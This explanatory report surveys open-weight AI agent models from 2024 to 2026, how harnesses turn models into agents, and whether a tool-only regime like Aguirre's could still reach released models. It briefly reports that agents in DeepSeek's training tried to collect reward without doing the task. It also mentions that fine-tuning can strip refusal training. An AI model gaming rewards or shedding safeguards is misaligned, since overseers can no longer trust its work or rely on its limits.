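# Open-weight AI agent models released from 2024 to 2026, and whether a later tool-only rule could still reach them

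## What is an open-weight agent model, and what would a tool-only rule restrict?

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing and taking actions through software tools with little human direction. Since 2024, developers in China, the United States and Europe have published the weights of models trained for agent work. Some authors have proposed what amounts to a tool-only regime, which would permit AI as an instrument under human direction and forbid or restrict general autonomous agents. If governments adopt such a regime, it will come after these releases.

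### Weights, inference and fine-tuning

Today's general AI models are neural networks, which are layers of small calculating units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength called a weight, and a large model has billions or even trillions of weights. To train the model, the developer runs enormous amounts of text or images through the network, scores the output, and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the score. The resulting model consists of files containing the weights and a modest amount of code that arranges them into layers.

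Inference is running a finished model on new input. A language model takes in some text, computes the next fragment of a word, adds it to the text and repeats until it reaches a stopping point. Inference doesn't change the weights, and it needs far less computation than training. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and that running it at the pace of human thought takes about 3 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. On those figures, the computation used to train GPT-4 could run one copy at human pace for about two hundred years. A great many organisations that could not afford to train such a model can therefore afford to run one.

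For a person or a small company, memory is often the tighter limit, because the machine normally has to hold all the weights at once. Developers commonly store each weight in 16 bits, or two bytes, so the version of Meta's Llama with 405 billion weights takes up about 810 gigabytes. Quantisation rounds every weight to a value that needs fewer bits. At four bits, the same model takes up roughly 200 gigabytes, but its answers are somewhat worse.

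Fine-tuning changes a finished model's weights through a further, much shorter round of training on data suited to some purpose, such as legal drafting or a minority language. The result is a derivative of the original model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples, which they generated with stronger models. Fine-tuning can also undo the training that made a model refuse harmful requests.

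### Open-weight and open source

Few of these models qualify as open source, although many people call them that. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has a separate definition for AI. It requires that users be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose without asking permission. The developer must also supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Bengio and colleagues note that Meta's Llama models fall short because Meta attaches restrictive licence conditions and publishes the inference code but not the training code.

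The missing training data and training code would help an outsider rebuild a model from scratch or find out why it behaves as it does. They matter less for control, because the weights and inference code are enough to run, copy or fine-tune the model. A restrictive licence may give the developer grounds to sue, but the model works just as well for someone who ignores the licence.

### How a model becomes an agent

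A language model on its own only turns text into more text. To open a file or send an email, it needs surrounding software, called a harness. Sebastian Raschka's *Components of A Coding Agent* describes an agent as a loop that uses a model with tools, memory and feedback from the environment, and the harness as the software that manages the prompts, tool use and control flow. Bengio and colleagues call this software scaffolding.

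A small programming job shows how the loop works. Suppose a project has a function that averages a list of numbers, and an automatic test fails because the function returns 6 instead of 4 for the numbers 2, 4 and 6. The user types an instruction to make the test pass. The harness adds a list of available tools (run a command, read a file, edit a file), with the format for requesting each one, and passes the whole text to the model. The model outputs a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names the command tool and the command that starts the tests. Nothing happens on the computer until the harness reads the tool call and runs the command. The harness then adds the result to the end of the text: one failure, expected 4, got 6, and the name of the file at fault.

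Then the harness runs the model again on the longer text. The output is a call to read that file, and the harness adds the file's contents, which show that the function divides the total by one less than the number of items. The third run produces an edit that corrects the divisor. The fourth produces a call to run the tests again, and they pass. The fifth produces a sentence reporting the repair and no tool call, so the harness stops and shows the sentence to the user. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes the same cycle in the company's own coding agent, where it repeats until the model stops making tool calls and produces a message for the user.

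The weights were identical in all five runs, and the only record of earlier steps was the text the harness kept. Much of what makes this system an agent therefore lies outside the model. If the user removes the tools, the same weights produce a chatbot that suggests a correction for the programmer to type in. If the harness waits for a person to approve every command, the system becomes a closely supervised assistant. When an open-weight model runs on the user's own machine, the user makes these choices and can reverse them in a minute.

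A harness cannot make every model a competent agent, though, because errors compound over the steps of a task. Aguirre points out that each step of a 20-step task must succeed about 97% of the time for the whole task to succeed even half the time. He attributes the passivity of earlier chat systems largely to this unreliability and only partly to design. Developers have since trained models specifically for tool calls and multistep tasks, so the release of an agent-trained model matters more than the release of a general model with a harness added.

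### Where Aguirre draws the line between tool and agent

Aguirre is executive director of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, and his essay contains one of the more detailed versions of a tool-only rule. He sorts systems by their autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). He sees the acute danger in systems that are high in all three, a combination he regards as unique to humans so far. He does not object to capable AI in itself or to every kind of agent.

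Aguirre uses "tool AI" to mean AI that stays out of that region and under human control. An auction-bidding bot is autonomous but neither general nor especially capable. A small language model is general but not autonomous or very capable, and AlphaGo, which beat the best human Go players, is highly capable only at that game. Systems with two of the properties, such as a self-driving car or a highly capable general "oracle" that only answers questions, are also potentially acceptable but take more work to manage. If a tool acts by itself, Aguirre wants a guarantee that limits its scope of action, stated as a numerical probability of failure with a reason to believe the number.

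He turns this into five risk tiers, labelled RT-0 to RT-4.

| Tier | What puts a system there | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three properties | No requirement | No requirement |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | No requirement | Depends on risk and use; possibly a safety case that national authorities approve |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | A safety case bounding the risk of major harm, independent audits, and approval from national authorities wherever people can use the model |
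| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Government approval of a safety and security plan | A safety case guaranteeing bounded risk, plus controllability, an off-switch that nobody can remove, and robustness to malicious use |
| RT-4 | Over 10²⁷ operations in training, or 10²⁰ a second in use | Prohibited until an international agreement lifts the cap | Prohibited on the same terms |

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. Alongside the tiers, Aguirre proposes strict liability for harm from systems that combine the three properties, so victims would not have to prove fault. The public summary on the Keep the Future Human website says more bluntly that nobody should build systems with high levels of all three until we can guarantee that they are secure.

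An agent-trained open-weight model can be placed on this scale, at least roughly. It is general, since it will attempt almost any task a user can put into words. Aguirre counts a system as strongly autonomous if it can perform, or can easily be made to perform, many-step tasks without significant human oversight. A model that does this reliably therefore belongs in at least RT-2. It moves up to RT-3 if it also matches human experts across a broad range of tasks. That bar is not far off, since Aguirre's example of a general system with strong intelligence is o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI announced in December 2024.

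RT-3 would in practice rule out publishing the weights. Anyone who has them can retrain the model or delete the safety code, so no developer can currently promise an off-switch that stays in place. Even RT-2 would be hard to meet with a public download, because people could use the model in every country and the developer would need approval in all of them. Aguirre allows no exemption for open weights, and he wants assessors to assume that people will remove any safeguard they can.

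The words "easily be made" broaden the restriction further. Aguirre concedes that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily turn autonomous, and under his liability scheme a model counts as passive only if it remains so "even under modest modification". A strong question-answering model with public weights could fail that test even if its developer never meant it to act. However, he lists GPT-4 as a system without strong autonomy, although he knew of AutoGPT, an early program that ran language models in an agent loop. He seems to mean models that do long tasks well with a harness, not every model that someone can attach to one. A regulator would have to test which models do.

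The numerical caps are easier to apply, but they barely restrict people who run existing models. Aguirre cites a figure as low as 3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second for running the 405-billion-weight Llama at human pace, so a user could run about 300,000 copies before reaching the cap of 10²⁰ operations a second. By his account, the training cap exceeded the computation used to train any model that existed when he wrote in March 2025. He also expects such caps to become less effective. In image recognition, the computation needed for a given level of performance has fallen about 2.5-fold a year, and if the most capable systems improve at the same rate, a fixed limit will not stay useful for long.

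### Why nobody can undo a release

A company that sells access to a closed model can withdraw it by switching off the service, and can correct a fault for every user at once. A developer that publishes its model's weights loses both abilities. Bengio and colleagues write that once anyone can download the weights, there is no way to roll back all existing copies. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can delete a model from their pages, which hinders casual wrongdoers but does little against a determined person who finds a copy on another site or already has one. The developer also cannot make anyone install a safer version.

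Aguirre reaches a similar conclusion by comparing software with hardware. Software costs almost nothing to copy, crosses borders easily and can be modified instantly. The specialised chips that train and run large models are expensive, and a handful of companies make them, which is why his proposal relies so heavily on counting and capping computation.

Once a model's weights are released, they can't be withdrawn from circulation. Use of the model can still end, because a copy does nothing until someone supplies hardware, electricity and a harness, and people may lose interest in old models. Closed models could also end up in circulation through theft, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025.

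### Stock and flow

Models that developers have already released and others have copied are harder for a late rule to reach than future releases. Licensing, liability and caps on training all work on future releases, because they apply to an identifiable developer who has not yet acted and has something to lose. For existing models, it is too late to influence the release, and the holders of copies may be numerous and unknown.

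Existing models and new releases are connected, because people make new models out of old ones. Under Aguirre's accounting rules, a fine-tuned model's training computation includes its parent's, so a derivative of a large model would count as large even if the fine-tuning took little computation. That would be harder to enforce against someone who fine-tunes privately on a few rented chips. Existing models also affect how regulators judge new ones. One common approach is to assess marginal risk, the extra danger that a release adds to what existing models already make possible. Each release may then look acceptable compared with the last, but Bengio and colleagues warn that the small increments can add up to a large total.

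A tool-only rule adopted in 2028 could fail from the start because of models already in circulation. That would happen if some of them are strong in all three of Aguirre's properties, copies are stored where no host can delete them, holders can run them on their own hardware, and the models stay dangerous even as newer systems and better defences appear. If any one of these conditions fails, a late rule that stopped only new releases could still achieve a good part of its purpose.

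## What shows that a released model was trained to act rather than to chat?

Counting agent models or writing a rule about them requires a way to recognise them. Agent training leaves traces in a release's files and in the developer's technical report and published test results. The files are the easiest evidence to check because anyone can open them, but they are also the easiest to alter.

### Chat templates and special tokens

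A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Developers reserve some of these as special tokens that mark structure, such as the end of a message. Most releases also include a chat template, a short script that turns a stored conversation into the single string of tokens the model takes as input. A plain chat model's template only needs places for standing instructions, the user's messages and the model's replies, while a template for tool use also needs places for a list of tools, the model's tool calls and their results.

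Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, prints its tool-calling format in an appendix to *Kimi K2* (2025). An example tool, get_weather, takes a place and an optional date. Suppose a user asks about the weather in Beijing on 1 October 2025. The harness first writes a message that declares the tools. The message opens with a special token, followed by the role name "tool_declare" and a second special token that separates the role from the content. The content describes get_weather and the type of each argument. Moonshot AI writes it in TypeScript, a programming language that needs less text for the job than JSON, the usual format for structured data. An end-of-message token closes the declaration, and the user's question follows as its own message.

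The model generates its reply one token at a time. The reply may begin with ordinary text. A special token then opens a section for tool calls, and another opens the first call. Ordinary tokens spell out the call's identifier, functions.get_weather:0, where the 0 means it is the first call in the conversation. A special token marks the start of the arguments, which ordinary tokens spell out in JSON: {"location": "Beijing, China", "date": "2025-10-01"}. Another special token ends the call. A second call, perhaps for Shanghai, could follow with the number 1, but this user asked only about Beijing, so the next token closes the section.

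The harness scans the output for these special tokens, which distinguish a request to run a tool from a sentence that only mentions one. It runs the function and adds a message with the role "tool" that contains the forecast under a heading that repeats the identifier. The identifier matches each result to its call when several run at once. The model then runs again to write the answer for the user.

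A well-formed tool call is weak evidence of agent training, because ordinary software can impose the format. Moonshot AI built a module called the enforcer to do this. Once the model generates the token that opens the tool section, the enforcer blocks any token that would break the template or the declared argument types. A harness can do much the same for a model with no agent training, though the call may still be the wrong one for the task.

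Some formatting choices are better evidence that a model was trained to act. The Chinese company DeepSeek adopted an XML-style format for tool calls in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) after finding that it reduced escaping failures. In JSON, every quotation mark inside a piece of text needs a backslash before it, and one missing backslash can make the whole call invalid. This rarely causes trouble with short arguments such as a city name, but a model that writes a 300-line program into a tool call has hundreds of chances to make a mistake.

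Another useful sign is whether a model handles its earlier reasoning differently when using tools than when chatting. Many recent models generate a long stretch of reasoning before they answer. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, discarded that reasoning when the next round of messages arrived. This suits a chat, in which the answer usually contains everything the next question needs. In a tool loop, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) explains, discarding it forced the model to reason through the entire problem again before every call. DeepSeek-V3.2 therefore keeps the reasoning while only tool results arrive and drops it when the user writes again. DeepSeek-V4 keeps all of it for the whole conversation when tools are in use, but still drops it in ordinary chat.

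### Synthetic tool use and reinforcement learning

Developers teach tool use partly by fine-tuning the model on trajectories, which are complete records of a task, including the tool calls and their results. Real trajectories are scarce, so developers generate them. For Kimi K2, Moonshot AI collected more than 3,000 real tools from GitHub and generated over 20,000 synthetic ones in areas such as financial trading and robot control. It then created thousands of agents by pairing different instructions with different sets of tools, and gave each agent tasks with written success criteria. Language models acted as users, a simulator stood in for the tools and sometimes returned failures, and another model judged the outcome. Only successful trajectories went into the training data. Because a simulator might mislead on coding tasks, Moonshot AI added sandboxes (isolated computers) that actually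 ran the code.

Tasks that a language model invents freely can include tools that don't exist or steps that cannot follow one another. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on another family of open models, describes a way to rule out impossible sequences. Its developers map which tools need another tool's output as input, as a booking needs the flight number from a flight search, and then build each task as a path through that map.

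Imitation has limits, so developers add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. DeepSeek's method, called GRPO, has the model attempt the same task several times and gives attempt *i* an advantage of

A_i = R_i − mean(R),

where R_i is the attempt's reward and mean(R) is the average for the group. If two attempts out of eight succeed and each success earns a reward of 1, the average is 0.25. The successes score +0.75 and the failures −0.25. Training then makes the tokens in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failures less likely. In agent training, one attempt may include dozens of tool calls, and the reward can depend on the final result alone. Training of this kind bears directly on the compounding errors that made early agents unreliable.

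The method needs tasks that a computer can mark. DeepSeek reports using 50,275 search tasks, 24,667 code-repair tasks, 5,908 problems for a code interpreter and 4,417 general agent tasks for DeepSeek-V3.2. To build the code-repair tasks, the company mined millions of pairs of problem reports and fixes from GitHub. It kept a case only if the real fix made at least one failing test pass and broke none that had passed before.

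An automated agent built the 1,827 synthetic environments used for the general tasks. In one task, the model must plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou without repeating a city, hotel or restaurant, on a food budget that depends on the price of the second night's hotel. Finding a valid plan takes a long search, but a short program can check it. On a sample of 50 general tasks, an earlier DeepSeek model solved 12% and the best closed model solved 62%, so the tasks were hard enough for a model to learn from.

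Other developers describe the same approach on a growing scale. Alibaba's announcement of Qwen3-Coder, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, calls the supply of environments the key challenge of agent reinforcement learning. Alibaba built a system that could run 20,000 of them in parallel, according to The Decoder. Moonshot AI's system for Kimi K2 supported over 10,000 sandboxes at once. One DeepSeek-V4 cluster manages hundreds of thousands, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) puts the demand for V4's successor at millions. Moonshot AI trained its 2026 flagship on long tasks with sandboxes that keep their state, according to *Kimi K3* (2026). The commentator codepointer, in *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, puts the number of sandboxes for that training at 51 million. This is probably a running total, so it isn't comparable with the other figures.

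DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash is another model trained for the harnesses that people use. DeepSeek ran the reinforcement learning across several versions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and other harnesses such as OpenCode. The company also describes problems that the developer of a pure chat model would have no reason to mention. Agents in training often tried to collect the reward without doing the task, or crashed their sandbox by accident, so DeepSeek restricted what each sandbox could reach.

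Developers' accounts of how they trained a model are strong evidence of intent, but outsiders can rarely check them because the training data stays private. A developer can also publish no report, but anyone can test the released weights.

### What the agent benchmarks measure

Developers who train models for agent work usually publish results on agent benchmarks, so their choice of tests is a clue to what a model was trained for. Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University put "agentic" in the subtitle of *GLM-4.5* (2025) and led with scores on customer service and software repair. For the model's successor, described in *GLM-5* (2026), they built a private test suite that includes long-horizon engineering tasks. The public tests that recur in these reports differ considerably in what they require.

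| Benchmark | Task | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Repair a real fault in an open-source Python project, given the problem report and the code | The project's tests pass |
| Terminal-Bench | Complete a job through a command line | Automatic checks on the result pass |
| BrowseComp | Find an obscure fact on the web | The short answer is correct |
| τ²-bench | Handle a simulated airline, retail or telecom customer, who can also take actions | The case ends in the correct state |
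| ACEBench | Choose and fill in calls from about 4,500 functions, mostly in short exchanges | The calls and outcomes are correct |

Tests of single tool calls don't distinguish well between chat models and agent-trained ones. Moonshot AI compared its Kimi K2 with DeepSeek-V3-0324, a general chat model that supports function calling, and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. On ACEBench, they scored 76.5, 72.7 and 70.5 respectively. On τ²-bench, where one mistake can ruin a long conversation, they scored 66.1, 48.8 and 37.3. Kimi K2's lead grew from 4 to 17 points over DeepSeek and from 6 to 29 over Qwen3. Moonshot AI was testing its own model, and it switched off reasoning in every model, which may have lowered Qwen3's scores. Even so, the pattern is what one would expect if agent training mainly improves a model's ability to take many correct steps in a row.

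The harness and the template also affect the score. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 46.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 inside Claude Code. Another harness, Terminus, passes tool results to the model as user messages, so DeepSeek's rules would have deleted the reasoning after every step. DeepSeek had to switch reasoning off there, and the model scored 39.3%. But on SWE-bench Verified, the same model scored between 72% and 74% across several harnesses, with reasoning on or off. A single published score may therefore understate what the weights can do.

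### Four releases compared

Four well-known releases show how the markers work together.

| Release | Tool tokens in the files | Reasoning between tool calls | Training for tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (Meta, July 2024) | Yes | No separate reasoning | Examples of search, Python and function calls |
| DeepSeek R1 (January 2025) | Yes | Discarded | None; reinforcement learning on reasoning problems |
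| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI, July 2025) | Yes | No separate reasoning | Simulated tool use, then reinforcement learning with sandboxes |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI, August 2025) | Yes | Kept until the final answer | Web browsing, Python and functions that users define |

All four models have tool-call tokens, so the tokens alone don't show that a model was trained to act. R1 is the clearest example. Its template could format tool calls because it inherited the format from DeepSeek's earlier chat model, but DeepSeek did not offer function calling with R1 on its own service until an update in May 2025. A harness can still run R1 in a loop, but its original training did not prepare it for that.

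Llama 3.1 is a chat model with basic function calling. Meta trained it to call a search engine, a Python interpreter and functions the user describes, and some of the training examples had several steps. Meta did not train it with reinforcement learning in environments that return the consequences of each action. Most of the tool-use scores Meta published came from tests of individual calls, which distinguish least between models.

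The first version of Kimi K2 lacks one of the markers because it generated no separate reasoning for a template to keep. Even so, the simulated tools, the sandboxes and the benchmark results leave little doubt that Moonshot AI trained it to act. For gpt-oss, both the files and the training fit a model built to act. Its message format gives reasoning, tool calls and final answers separate channels, and OpenAI published scores on software repair and customer service. But OpenAI introduced the two models as "open-weight reasoning models", so a rule that relied on the developer's label would have missed them.

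### Why developers' labels are a poor basis for a rule

Newer releases are harder to sort than these four, because one set of weights now both acts and chats. DeepSeek trained separate specialists for V4 in fields such as mathematics, coding, agent work and instruction following. It then merged more than ten of them through distillation, in which a single student model learns to match its teachers' output. Moonshot AI did something similar with nine specialists for Kimi K3, according to *Kimi K3*, a set of study notes by Diogenes / Oratis on the company's report. There is no separate agent file that a rule could forbid while leaving the chatbot alone. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card labels it a "native multimodal agentic model", but the same download answers ordinary questions.

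Models with closely related names can also be trained differently. DeepSeek trained an experimental variant, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, exclusively on reasoning data, whereas it trained the main model on a mix of reasoning, agent work and human preferences. The two share an architecture, so an inspector who looked only at the network's structure could not tell which one was trained to act.

A developer who wanted to escape a rule on "agent models" could easily call the release an assistant, leave the tool section out of the template and publish no training report. Users could still write a new template in an afternoon, because a template is plain text and the learned behaviour is in the weights. The developer could also release a general model and let others train it as an agent.

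That last route is already practical, at least on a small scale. In one experiment, *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) used reinforcement learning on a multi-turn coding task to train an eight-billion-weight Llama model that DeepSeek had previously trained to imitate R1's reasoning. Even when both versions had many attempts at each problem, the newly trained one solved more problems than the original, so the training had done more than make existing successes more frequent.

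The data and software for training agents are also becoming easier to get. *Unlocking Implicit Experience* (2026) describes a way to generate multi-step tool-use examples from ordinary text, without predefined tools, and models trained on those examples improved significantly on benchmarks. The software that ran Kimi K3's training sandboxes is public under the permissive MIT licence, according to Open Source For You. Training a model as large as K3 in this way would still take a great deal of hardware.

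A label-based rule would also catch models that pose no comparable danger. The same study of multi-turn reinforcement learning trained an eight-billion-weight model, InternVL3.5-8B, to play FrozenLake, a toy game in which the player crosses a grid without falling through holes in the ice. By any technical description, that model was trained to act over many steps. A small model that turns spoken commands into calls to a thermostat would have tool tokens and probably synthetic tool-use training data, but it might never complete a 20-step task.

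Testing the weights directly would deal with both problems, but it is harder for a regulator than reading a label. Inspectors would have to restore any missing template and try several harnesses, since a poor match between template and harness can lower a model's score by several points. They would need long tasks, because short ones barely distinguish an agent from a chatbot. They would also have to allow for some further training, because Aguirre's definition counts a model as strongly autonomous if people can easily make it so.

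## Which agent models have Chinese laboratories released?

The largest open-weight agent models come from Chinese companies. In the first seven months of 2026, the largest new open model from a Chinese laboratory each month had between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion parameters (another word for weights), according to a survey by the hosting site Hugging Face that Wallstreetcn summarised in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026). Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek's models, Moonshot AI's Kimi, and GLM from Zhipu AI (now called Z.ai) make up most of the Chinese releases. MiniMax, Xiaomi and Tencent have released agent models too.

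Most of these are mixture-of-experts models, so their sizes are given as two numbers, total weights and active weights. Such a model divides most of its weights into many small networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. According to its model card, Moonshot AI's 2026 flagship, Kimi K3, has 896 experts. For each token it uses 16 of them and computes with about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights, or less than 4%. The total determines how much memory a user needs, and the number of active weights largely determines how much computation each token takes.

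The table gives the main releases, with a dash for any detail that remains unconfirmed.

| Model | Released | Total parameters | Active parameters | Licence | Weights published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | April 2025 | 235 billion | 22 billion | Apache 2.0 | Yes |
| Qwen3-Coder | July 2025 | 480 billion | 35 billion | Apache 2.0 | Yes |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 2026 | — | — | — | Yes |
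| Qwen3.8-Max | 2026 | — | — | — | Unconfirmed |
| Qwen4-Max | November 2026 | 2.4 trillion | — | None | No |
| Qwen4-35B-A3B | December 2026 | 35 billion | 3 billion | Apache 2.0 | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | DeepSeek's own | Yes |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 671 billion | 37 billion | MIT | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 671 billion | 37 billion | MIT | Yes |
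| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | MIT | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | By September 2026 | — | — | — | Yes |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | Modified MIT | Yes |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | Modified MIT | Yes |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | Moonshot AI's own | Yes |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | October 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | Moonshot AI's own | Yes |
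| GLM-4.5 | July 2025 | 355 billion | 32 billion | MIT | Yes |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | 744 billion | 40 billion | MIT | Yes |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 753 billion | — | MIT | Yes |
| GLM-5.3 | By September 2026 | — | — | — | Yes |
| MiniMax-M2 | October 2025 | 230 billion | 10 billion | MIT | Yes |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro (Xiaomi) | September 2026 | — | — | — | Yes |
| Hy3 (Tencent) | July 2026 | 299 billion | — | — | Yes |

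Leaderboards are a poor guide to which models anyone can download. The November 2026 ranking from ITHome (2026), a Chinese technology news site, lists Qwen 3.8 Max, GLM 5.3 and Tencent's newer Hy4 alongside closed American models without marking which have public weights. News reports give better evidence for some of them. In September 2026, SiliconANGLE reported in *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* that Xiaomi had compared its new model with GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, which are also open. VentureBeat's coverage of the same launch included DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Whether Hy4 has public weights remains unconfirmed.

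### How DeepSeek R1 changed release policy

Chinese laboratories were already publishing weights before 2025. Alibaba had released several generations of Qwen, and DeepSeek published V3 in December 2024. But Hugging Face's *One Year Since the “DeepSeek Moment”* (2026) says the industry still centred on closed models at the time. Open models mainly served researchers and customers with special needs such as privacy, and companies short of computing power debated whether to publish weights at all.

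DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. The company had not trained it to use tools, but it influenced other companies' decisions. Hugging Face gives several reasons. DeepSeek published its training method along with the weights, so other teams could add reasoning to their own models without starting from scratch. The licence also removed legal doubt. DeepSeek had issued V3 under its own licence, which prohibited certain uses, including military ones. It released R1 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the software if they keep the copyright notice. Companies that had relied on closed models began to put R1 straight into their products. Managers elsewhere in China also moved on from whether they could build such a model to how to do it well.

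Baidu published nothing on Hugging Face in 2024 and more than 100 items in 2025, while ByteDance and Tencent increased their releases eight- to ninefold. Baidu and Moonshot AI, which had kept most of their work closed, moved towards open release between February and July 2025. A company can publish many variants of one model in separate repositories, so these counts are better evidence of a change in policy than of the number of new models.

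It is harder to know how much of this R1 caused. Hugging Face emphasizes conditions that all Chinese developers shared, including scarce computing power, cost pressure and regulation. In its account, the companies never agreed among themselves to publish their models, but the same constraints led them to the same policy. R1 may mainly have shown them that the policy worked. Hugging Face also has a commercial interest in this account, since its business depends on developers publishing models.

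### From chat models to agents

Chinese laboratories moved to agent models in July 2025, when three of them released Kimi K2, Qwen3-Coder and GLM-4.5 within about three weeks. Moonshot AI was already promoting K2, the first of these, for "general agentic tasks" alongside mathematics and coding when Chen reported its release for the South China Morning Post in *Chinese unicorn Moonshot launches AI model Kimi K2 in red-hot open-source market*. The company even put a guide to tool calls in the repository for *Kimi-K2-Base*, the version it had not trained to follow instructions.

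MiniMax released M2, a model for coding and agents, in October 2025, and limited it to 10 billion active parameters to reduce running costs. Moonshot AI followed in November with K2 Thinking, which reasons between tool calls, and DeepSeek released V3.2, with tool use as a central feature, in December. Moonshot AI then released K2.5 early in 2026 and open-sourced K2.6 in April (CnTechPost, *Moonshot releases and open-sources latest model Kimi K2.6*, 2026). That summer, Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which it built for long tasks, and Tencent released Hy3, which Hugging Face's *Four weeks of open weights* (2026) describes as "positioned on stronger agent capabilities and product reliability". Within eleven days, Tencent added compressed versions of Hy3 for users with less memory.

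By then the companies were selling agents as well as models. Moonshot AI has a coding harness, Kimi Code, and an office product, Kimi Work. Alibaba promotes Qwen4-Max as a teammate and offers it in its own work and coding applications, according to *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026).

The reason is commercial. Developers that sell access charge by the token, and an agent rereads its growing record of the task at every step. Qwen4-Max costs $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens, so a chat question with 2,000 tokens of input and 500 of output costs about half a cent. The average task on Work360, Alibaba's internal test, costs $1.67, roughly 300 times as much. Alibaba advertises that figure as a saving, because the average was $4.43 with Qwen3.8-Max.

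### Kimi K3's release

Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and offered it as a service before publishing the weights. A placeholder page on Hugging Face, *Upcoming release* (2026), counted down to 27 July and advertised "tool calling, browsing, and multi-step planning". Moonshot AI met that date. It published the weights with a technical report and three pieces of its training infrastructure, as Lv (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*.

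Reports differ on K3's size. Fortune (2026) gave it 2.7 trillion parameters, while Moonshot AI and the Beijing municipal government, in *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026), gave 2.8 trillion. Hugging Face's figure of 2.78 trillion probably explains the difference, since it rounds to 2.8 and truncates to 2.7. K3 was far larger than the previous leaders among Chinese models, DeepSeek's V4-Pro and the delivery company Meituan's LongCat-2.0, which both had 1.6 trillion parameters according to Prothom Alo's *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model*.

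Moonshot AI published K3's files eleven days after announcing the model, which gave outsiders a short chance to examine it while the company could still withhold them. Before the release, American and British government evaluators tested K3's cyberattack skills in a preliminary assessment, and TechInformed reports that it completed a simulated network attack in one of ten attempts.

K3.1 Pro followed three months later. Moonshot AI made it by giving K3 much more reinforcement learning, across what its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* calls "hundreds of downstream domains". The company promised the weights by 4 November and released them on Hugging Face that day, which TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed the next day. The files take up about 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits per weight, or about 1.4 terabytes at four bits, according to ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi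 K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. Although anyone can legally download K3.1 Pro, very few people own a machine that can hold it.

### What the Kimi K3 licence requires

The *Kimi K3* licence opens with wording close to the MIT text and gives anyone free permission to use, modify, fine-tune, redistribute and sell the model, but it adds a condition for companies that sell access. Lv describes it as a modified MIT licence, but that name was correct for K2's licence, which only required very successful products to display the model's name.

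Moonshot AI defines "Model as a Service" as giving third parties access to inference or fine-tuning with meaningful control over the inputs, parameters or training data. A company that runs such a business needs a separate agreement with Moonshot AI before using K3 commercially if it and its affiliates have combined revenue from all sources of more than $20 million over any twelve consecutive months.

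K3's licence exempts internal use, so a bank of any size that runs the model on its own servers to check its software owes Moonshot AI nothing. A start-up that sells access to K3 needs no agreement while its revenue stays below the threshold. A large cloud company's other business already puts it over the threshold, so it must negotiate before it sells any access. A firm that builds K3 into a coding assistant does not count as selling access, because its customers get a finished product and not the model itself. Nor does a firm that only relays requests to another company's servers.

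The display rule requires any commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue to show "Kimi K3" prominently in its interface. Users of Moonshot AI's own services and its certified partners are exempt from both conditions. K3.1 Pro has the same two conditions, with its own name in the display rule, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

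These terms are stricter than those of most Chinese releases. Of the 178 Chinese models with more than 20 billion parameters in the Hugging Face survey, 59% used Apache 2.0 and 22% used MIT. Apache 2.0 is also permissive, and it adds rights to any patents the contributors hold in the work. DeepSeek and Zhipu AI used MIT even for models with 700 billion to 1.65 trillion parameters.

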